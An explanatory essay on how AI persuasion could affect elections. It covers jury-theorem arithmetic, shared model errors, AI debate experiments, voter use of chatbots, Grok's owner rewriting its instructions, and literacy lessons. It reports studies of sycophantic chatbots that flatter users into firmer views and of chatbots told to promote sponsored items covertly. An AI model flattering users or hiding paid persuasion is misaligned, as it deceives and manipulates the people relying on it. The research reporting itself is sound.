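Persuasion changes the result of an election only if enough people change sides. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the standard account of when a majority gets the right answer. His jury theorem implies that a large group can be very reliable when it votes by majority, even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. It also implies that a little persuasion toward the wrong answer can make the same group reliably wrong.

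### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter chooses the correct one with the same probability, p. The voters are also independent, so if one voter is right, that doesn't make another any more likely to be right. For an odd number of voters, n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

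Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Suppose three voters decide independently and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter.

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, and less likely if p is below it. The votes are like tosses of a slightly biased coin. Either side may come up more often in ten tosses, but the favored side almost certainly will in a million.

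| Each voter's chance of being right (p) | Majority right, 1,001 voters | Majority right, 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.51 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.501 | 53% | 98% |
| 0.499 | 47% | 2% |
| 0.49 | 26% | almost 0% |

In the larger electorate, a campaign that lowers p from 0.501 to 0.499 misleads only one voter in 500, but the majority goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. If p started at 0.55, the campaign would have to mislead more than one voter in 20 to do the same. Small effects therefore matter a great deal when opinion is almost evenly divided and hardly at all otherwise. This is equally true of honest campaigns, which can move a close vote to the right answer.

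Experiments on AI persuasion measure average attitudes, usually without assuming that either side is correct. A persuasive effect of 13 points therefore doesn't mean that p falls by 0.13. If answers form a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 25, raising everyone's answer by one point moves about 1.6% of people across the midpoint. In the earlier example, where one voter in 20 has a conversation that shifts their answer by 13 points, about 1% of voters would cross. That would reverse a referendum split 50.4 to 49.6 but not one split 52 to 48. Even fewer would cross if most people held strong views.

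### When voters make the same mistakes

Real voters are not independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but votes can still have common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If a newspaper misreports the cost of a new railway, all its readers become more likely to vote the wrong way on it, and their mistakes no longer cancel out.

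A formula from survey statistics estimates how much information correlated votes contain. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to AI. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, n votes are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 would be impossible to notice between two people, but it makes 1,001 votes worth only 1,001 / 11 = 91. With p at 0.52, a majority of 91 independent voters is right about 65% of the time, compared with 90% for 1,001. A larger electorate would barely help, because the formula can't give more than 1/ρ, or 100 votes here.

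The 65% figure is approximate because the result also depends on the source of the correlation. One possible source is a chatbot that many people consult. Suppose each of 1,001 voters has a 10% chance of copying the same chatbot and otherwise decides alone, and that the chatbot and voters who decide alone are each right 52% of the time. The chance that any two voters both copy the chatbot is 0.1 × 0.1, which produces the correlation of 0.01. When the chatbot is right, the majority almost always is too. When it is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to 0.9 × 0.52 = 46.8%, and the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 53% of the time, hardly more often than the chatbot.

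Shared advice can also help. If the chatbot in this example were right 95% of the time, the majority would be too, up from 90% without advice. Because the electorate becomes about as reliable as its adviser, whether the advice helps depends on whether the chatbot is set up to be accurate or to support a campaign's side.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for shared evidence. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way. Almost all the evidence about Saddam Hussein came from the same officials, so a hundred million voters could not be much more reliable than the officials' information.

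### Do AI models share their mistakes?

A voter who consults several chatbots gets less protection from error than she might expect, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the formula above, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models, whose votes were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

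The same problem affects predictions about the world. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

These shared errors harm an electorate only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found no clear evidence that the launch of ChatGPT had pulled users' forecasts towards the models' errors. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, an advantage most voters lack, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

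People who share information tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines data from a forecasting tournament in which teammates could see each other's forecasts. Teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams, though the teams may not have been randomly assigned. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. If this holds for voters, teaching everyone the same way to check claims should be safer than giving everyone the same answers.

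AI can also make people's mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which a measure of shared errors fell from 47 to 26 while people had AI help. The AI presumably corrected common mistakes. Unlike a campaign's chatbot, though, it was designed to find the right answer.

### Rival persuaders

In most elections, both sides would have persuasive models. If the models are equally persuasive and every voter hears both, their effects may cancel out and leave p unchanged.

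Two persuaders who are equal on average may not be equal in every election. Suppose the correct side has the better model half the time, which raises p, the chance that each voter is right, by 0.02. The rest of the time, p falls by 0.02. In an electorate of 1,001 where p would otherwise be 0.52, it becomes either 0.54 or 0.50. The majority is then right 99% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or about 75% overall, compared with 90% without the persuaders. Variation of this kind moves any electorate's accuracy closer to 50%, which is an improvement only if the majority was usually wrong.

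Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could depend on who has access to the strongest AI. Since rich campaigns are not right more often than poor ones, unequal access would add this kind of noise. If the same side always had the better model, that advantage would push every vote in its favour, whether or not it was right.

The majority is more likely to be right if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. If persuasion on balance raised p from 0.52 to just 0.53, a majority of 1,001 voters would be right 97% of the time. In the single conversations described earlier, the truth had an advantage mainly when the models had to be accurate or the listeners knew something about the subject. A debate might also give the truth an advantage, because each side can point out what the other has left out.

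### Debates before a judge

No one seems to have run a large experiment yet in which rival political chatbots argue with the same voters. The closest evidence comes from research on supervising AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person who knows less than either system decides which answer is right. The three expected the honest system to win because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie.

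Early experiments used questions about a text that only the debaters could read, not the judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate made judges more accurate in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters improved accuracy further, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiments usually compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judged these advisers, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who can quote the text makes it much harder to obscure evidence, but political arguments rarely have one text that settles them.

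Two newer experiments with human judges come closer to politics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. One or two copies of GPT-4o argued about each claim, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions.

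Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules. Participants picked one of two statements, then either read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then picked again. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

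| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| True general belief at the start | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
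| False general belief at the start | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Debate improved people's judgement in both experiments, but one-sided advice did not improve it overall. In the COVID-19 experiment, about half of the judges who had been right gave up the right answer when a single adviser argued for a false one. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. The debates raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

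The COVID-19 experiment is the stronger evidence, with 448 sessions of each kind, though the same 68 people judged all of them. Carro and colleagues had 92 people in their debate group and 80 in their single-adviser group. The debate group started 10 percentage points lower, which left it more room to improve. It finished 9 points ahead, but a gap that size could easily be chance in groups this small, and 57.6% is not far above guessing.

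*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that a single adviser may do badly in such comparisons because researchers force it to defend answers it would not endorse. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find the best way to use an honest AI. But campaigns tell their chatbots which side to defend, so an adviser forced to defend an assigned answer is a reasonable model of a campaign's chatbot.

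Carro and colleagues also tested whether a majority did better than its members. They put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. People who read debates in these experiments were right about 59% of the time afterwards, and the jury theorem predicts about 63% for a majority of three independent judges who are that accurate. The close match may be partly luck, because there were only 72 groups. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate afterwards, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after.

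The judges in these experiments had to hear both sides, and the two debaters were copies of the same model with equal space. Voters can avoid the other side's chatbot, and those who do are like someone with a single adviser. The results therefore support giving both sides an equal hearing more than they support leaving rival campaigns to compete.

### Do political questions have correct answers?

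Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised topics because many of them have no objective answer to score the judges against. Critics raise the same problem with applying the jury theorem to politics. If two people disagree about whether a country should accept higher taxes for better hospitals, there may be no correct answer for the majority to reach.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theorem needs only a standard of correctness independent of the vote. That standard could come from values a society already shares, so the theorem doesn't require universal moral truths. Many political disputes are also partly factual. For example, the question of whether the new taxes would shorten waiting times has an answer even if nobody agrees on the value of shorter waits, and a campaign can mislead voters about that answer.

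In other versions of the theorem, each voter judges which option is better for her, not which serves the common good, and the majority tends to find the option that suits most people. This is close to Popper's idea that people can judge a government by how it has affected them. Persuasion can still lead the majority to the wrong option, for example by convincing tenants that a rent law will help them when it will make them worse off. Even a majority that judges its own interests correctly may choose something that helps most people slightly and hurts a few badly.

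### Party loyalty and evidence

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most people vote according to social identity and party loyalty rather than by weighing evidence, and often adopt their party's opinions afterwards. They also doubt that voters judge governments sensibly by results. Their best-known example is that New Jersey's beach towns seem to have punished President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 for a series of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined that case in 2018 and found little good evidence that the attacks affected the vote, but much more research supports the argument about party loyalty.

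Party loyalty need not lead a majority to the wrong answer if each side has the same number of loyal voters. In an electorate of a million with 450,000 loyal voters on each side, the other 100,000 decide the result, and their majority will almost always be right if each of them has a 52% chance of being right. But if the side that is wrong has 460,000 loyal voters and the other has 440,000, more than 60% of the uncommitted voters must choose correctly for the right side to win. A 52% chance each is then too low, even though no one has been persuaded of anything.

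Loyalty also makes voters harder to persuade, whether or not the persuader is honest. So Achen and Bartels's account weakens both Soros's claim that voters are easy to manipulate and the hope that better arguments will win.

### What epistemic democrats reply

Epistemic democrats defend democracy partly because they think it tends to make good decisions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can outperform a small group of experts, because its members see a problem from different angles and make different mistakes. On this view, most voters do not need to be well informed. For example, a nurse, a builder and a bus driver may each misunderstand most of a budget but notice different problems with it.

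This is a good answer to the complaint that voters are ignorant, but a weaker one to the worry about persuasion. Ignorant voters who guess independently lower p towards one half, and the few who know something can still decide the vote. A persuader who misleads many people in the same way can push p below one half, and then adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. If many people rely on a few similar models, this could also remove some of the variety that Landemore's argument depends on. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns of such a monoculture of beliefs but does not measure it.

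The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), dismisses the jury theorem as "too shaky a basis" for defending democracy and argues only that democratic decisions should be better than random ones. He also rejects rule by the knowledgeable, because nobody can identify them well enough to justify their rule to everyone else. That objection still holds if AI misleads voters, since their mistakes wouldn't show who should rule instead, and an elite that consulted the same chatbots might share the same errors. But one-sided persuasion could make democracy fail even Estlund's standard, because a majority with p below one half is right less often than a coin toss.

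The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that the jury theorem leaves out how democracies learn by trying policies and changing the ones that fail. Popper cared most about this part of democracy, and it makes a single mistaken vote less serious. If a majority is wrong 35% of the time and its mistakes are independent from one election to the next, it will be wrong three times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.35³). But if the same persuader misleads voters in the same way before each election, they are much less likely to notice the mistake in later votes.

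## What do everyday chatbots do to voters' beliefs, and who steers them?

Soros imagined a persuader working for a campaign, but people also ask general-purpose chatbots about politics on their own initiative. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Mia Taylor, in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot, which listed dozens of local contests, and asked Claude whom to vote for, and that Claude at first declined to answer. No campaign had to find these voters or persuade them to start typing, which is the stage where most political texting fails.

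### How many voters ask?

Only a minority of voters use chatbots for politics, and estimates of how many depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% used chatbots for news, but it asked a different question, so the two figures don't show how fast use grew. In a Gallup poll that May, 7% relied on AI for news and information "a great deal" or "a fair amount", according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

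People use chatbots a little more for elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered American voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% expected to use Google Search, which may also show them an AI summary. *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a Verasight poll, found that 63% of respondents were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

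Worldwide, the share of people who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call them their main source.

Craplet, Lapointe and Zulfikarpasic (2026), in *IA et politique*, report that in December 2025, 27% of adults in France planned to ask AI about the programmes in the March 2026 municipal elections. On election day, a survey of 4,145 registered voters in all but the smallest towns found that 11% had used AI for information. Lévy (2026), in *IA et politique*, notes that this put AI last among 14 sources, well behind leaflets at 59%. In answer to a separate question, 16% said they had used AI to help them choose: 7% said it had confirmed their choice, 5% that it had changed their mind, and 4% that it had helped them when they had not known what to do.

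The figures of 11% and 16% are hard to reconcile, because anyone who used AI to choose must have got some information from it. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. But even if only one in five of those who reported a change was right, AI would have changed the choice of 1% of voters. Only 9% of the AI users had always known how they would vote, compared with 32% of non-users. In the American poll, by contrast, undecided voters were the least likely to plan to ask a chatbot.

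### Do chatbots leave people better informed?

People who look up political facts with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They had already found that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election.

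In the experiment, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by nearly the same amount in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search engine users. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found that people learned roughly as much from ChatGPT as from Google in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety.

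In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden instructions. One version supported whatever the user already believed, and another argued for a side chosen at random. On average, neither left people less well informed than the standard version did. This is surprising, because GPT-4o moved opinions by around ten points in other experiments.

Averaging may explain part of the difference. If a model argues for the true side with half its users and for the false side with the other half, the gains and losses can cancel out. The result is therefore much more reassuring about chatbots that err in random directions than about one that leans the same way with everybody. People looking up particular facts may also give a chatbot less opportunity to persuade them than people who have agreed to a debate.

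### Asking Grok

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Reading the AI's verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other research. But when people knew a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently.

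*Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, describes Grok as widely but shallowly used. A wrong verdict can do harm if nobody follows it up. In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people became less likely to believe true headlines that the AI had wrongly labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when the AI was unsure.

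Models have improved since then, but they still struggle with breaking news. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the fighting in June 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be delighted if that many students could do the same with a search engine.

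The sources a model is given greatly affect its answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had already rated. The models did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence. Whoever selects a chatbot's evidence can therefore make its answers more accurate or slant them.

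### Helping people to deliberate

AI can also help people discuss politics with each other. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported on the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion, and the model drafts a statement that all of them might accept. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 British residents took part, and they preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators.

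The groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts gave the minority somewhat more than its proportional weight. A mediator therefore has some power over the outcome even if it takes no side.

Private conversations with chatbots don't seem to reduce political division the way deliberative polls do, in which citizens discuss an issue together before giving their opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 chatbot conversations with such polls. About 44% of the people who talked to a model said it had changed their views, but the conversations had no detectable effect on the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the deliberative polls had narrowed. One plausible reason is that people in a deliberative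 poll have to listen to opponents who mean what they say.

### Mistakes about elections

Chatbots do worse on practical questions about elections. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This measure counts one wrong detail in a long answer the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's AI, when asked common voter questions, directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

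The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, which is a serious harm to her, but it changes the result only if the people it misleads mostly support the same side. A recommendation is more likely to push many voters in one direction.

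### Slanted chatbots and writing assistants

A chatbot with a deliberate slant can shift people's views in a few minutes. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss policies with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or had no added slant. Supporters of both parties tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when their own party usually opposes it. Many of the policies were obscure, so participants had few opinions to defend.

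Writing assistants, by contrast, suggest words for people to use as their own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions affected both what they wrote and the beliefs they reported in a survey afterwards. This is closer than any argumentative chatbot to Soros's picture of influence below the level of awareness, because nobody openly tries to persuade the writer.

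Models may also shift opinion when nobody has told them to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although the researchers had not asked the models to support him. That is roughly the effect of one voter in 50 switching from Trump to Biden, which is small but could decide an election. The study also found that all 18 models it tested favored Biden in simulated votes.

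Later models have drawn similar complaints. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Supporters of both parties thought most models slanted left, though Republicans saw a much stronger slant. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted.

An answer that people perceive as slanted may still be accurate, because the evidence sometimes favours one side. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, researching a topic made people's views slightly more progressive, and a search engine had the same effect as a chatbot. So a change in people's views after they use a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot is biased.

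Slant is also hard to measure because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary. During the 2024 campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers. They found that the models were sensitive to steering (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 another MIT team found that answers could differ from one user to the next. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu quotes the team as saying it was too early to reach firm conclusions about systematic bias. A regulator who tests a chatbot from a new account could miss the answers it gives a committed Republican.

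### Flattery

Chatbots often agree with their users too readily, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Johnson told NPR that ChatGPT was "just kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot may select information that supports a user's existing leanings: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

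Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and thought they were unbiased. The change in opinion seems to have come more from one-sided facts than from compliments.

Flattery hardens left-wing and right-wing opinions alike, so it doesn't favour either party. If a referendum is heading for the right answer, a flattering chatbot may not prevent that. But flattery undermines the criticism that Popper relied on. A voter who tests her opinion on a chatbot and gets praise may think the opinion has survived criticism, even though the chatbot didn't criticise it.

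### Paying for a place in the answer

Soros thought money could buy the techniques of persuasion. With a chatbot that people already trust, a sponsor might be able to buy a recommendation directly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by asking 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were "sponsored", so readers uninfluenced by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

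| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

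What the chatbot said about the sponsored books influenced people's choices far more than listing those books first, which made little difference. The label and warning had no reliable effect. When the chatbot hid the promotion, it was about a third less successful at selling sponsored books, but it still sold them nearly twice as often as the search engine did.

Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

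It is easier to influence which book people choose than which president. Most people have no loyalty to a novel they haven't heard of, no rival publisher is there to argue against the chatbot, and the reader decides on the spot. Eight weeks of covert argument about an economic policy moved people by only 1 percentage point. Hidden promotion seems to work much better when people have no opinion yet and have asked for a suggestion.

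Some votes are like that. Several people NPR interviewed used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage, such as those lower down an American ballot. Suppose 15% of voters ask a chatbot about two little-known candidates for judge, and it secretly promotes one of them. In the book experiment, the gap between the secretive chatbot and the search engine was 18 percentage points. If the chatbot won over that share of the voters who asked, the candidate would gain 2.7 percentage points (0.15 × 18). The real gain would probably be smaller, because many people ask for facts without wanting a recommendation, and the ballot may show each candidate's party.

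In the experiment, counting how often each book appeared, or which came first, would have caught very little of the promotion. Anyone auditing chatbots during an election would therefore have to examine how the chatbot describes each candidate, and compare this with what it says when nobody is paying.

### What an owner can change

A chatbot's owner can steer it without being paid to. Developers give a model instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and they can rewrite them overnight. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility rates, which Musk had publicly worried about for years.

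The New York Times put a set of survey questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that the July changes had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk could change a particular answer within a day, but he had much less control over its other answers.

This case came to light partly because Musk had announced his intentions and xAI published Grok's instructions. An owner who changed the training without announcing it would be much harder to catch. No one measured whether the new answers changed any votes. *@Grok Is This True?* found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse is true for Perplexity. An owner with an audience like this may reinforce opinions more often than change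 them, as a partisan newspaper does.

### Does cheap persuasion help the rich or the small?

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns may get better models than their rivals, and the firms that build the models may gain influence because they control the models' output. But they also suggest that AI could help small groups that can't afford professional campaigners, because it makes skilled advocacy cheap.

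The counter-argument is strong on technique. A tenants' association can use the same public model as a federation of landlords, and its arguments can be just as good. The association will have more trouble finding people to talk to. At $3 a conversation, close to what Chen and colleagues paid, tenants with $3,000 could buy 1,000 conversations, while landlords with $150,000 could buy 50,000. So the premise that money can buy persuasive techniques matters less when everyone has good ones, and money mainly buys exposure. That would change if developers reserved their most persuasive models for the customers who paid most.

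The firms that build chatbots already have that exposure, and many of their users trust what they read. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. In the 27 countries where it asked about checking sources, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% often or always clicked through to the original story, so more than half of these users usually relied on the chatbot's version.

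Voters can't remove a chatbot's owner as they can a government, and the owner is often in another country. Craplet and colleagues point out that the AI tools French people use most are foreign, with ChatGPT used by 50% of adults and Gemini by 42%. Dissatisfied users can switch to a rival in a minute, which gives developers more reason to avoid an obvious slant than a subtle one. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot tried to persuade people without warning them, only 22% reported noticing bias, and only 15% did when it also hid its aim.

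## Do Soros's remedies work against AI persuasion?

Soros wanted schools and the media to teach the public about the techniques of deception, and he wanted someone to name and shame the people who use them. He also wanted voters to punish deceivers and watchdogs to identify them. Researchers have tested versions of the first two remedies against chatbots, and each reduced persuasion by about half under some conditions.

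### A lesson a few sentences long

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a very short lesson. They told people that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may show only one side of an issue.

The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which relied on either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. A computer chose at random who read the lesson beforehand. The model argued against each person's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

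The lesson reduced the average change in opinion by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. It worked about equally well across topics and against both factual and emotional appeals. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would argue for gave them no detectable extra protection.

The figure of one half is rough. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and then averaged them. In points, people who hadn't read the lesson moved by about 8 on average, and the lesson reduced this by about 2, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. But people with strong opinions tend to give slightly milder answers when asked again, whatever they have heard in between. Some of the 8 points may be this drift, which no lesson could prevent, so the lesson may have blocked more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

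This is still good evidence for Soros's claim that people can learn to resist. But participants read the lesson just before the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether a lesson in school would still work on election day.

### Does the lesson also block the truth?

A lesson that makes people distrust everything from a chatbot would not help them track the truth. Earlier, when both sides' models had to be accurate, the true side led by about 6 points. If a lesson halved the effect of both models, voters would be harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and that lead would shrink to about 3 points.

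Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their lesson weakens true claims as much as false ones. They chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say that the effect on beneficial persuasion needs further research. They found that the lesson had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. That is mildly reassuring, but people can trust AI in general as much as before and still dismiss a correct argument from a chatbot that the lesson taught them to suspect.

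Some people do resist correct arguments for this reason. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) discuss transcripts in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Teaching such people that chatbots can be biased could give them another reason not to listen.

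This drawback may be small when the chatbot has strong evidence. In the earlier debunking experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to the AI's effect. However, that notice was milder than Orchinik and Rand's lesson because it didn't mention bias or manipulation.

A longer lesson didn't change how much people believed true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify common techniques, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They taught some of their 749 American participants to recognise these techniques and had them practise on three examples. One version of the lesson added a reminder that a claim can use a persuasive technique and still be true. All participants then rated the believability of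 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

True claims averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, with or without a lesson. The full lesson widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims but hardly changed it for familiar ones. Of the people who had to take a lesson, 15% dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated.

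The reminder may matter. When Guo and colleagues taught the techniques to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder, the model's ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims did not fall. People showed no such loss, but teachers have little reason to leave it out.

Guo and colleagues tested short statements, but the most persuasive political chatbots rely mainly on supplying many facts. Someone who has learned to notice appeals to fear may find nothing suspicious in 37 calmly worded claims about housing. Orchinik and Rand's warning about one-sided information fits these chatbots better, because it is a reminder to ask what the chatbot has left out.

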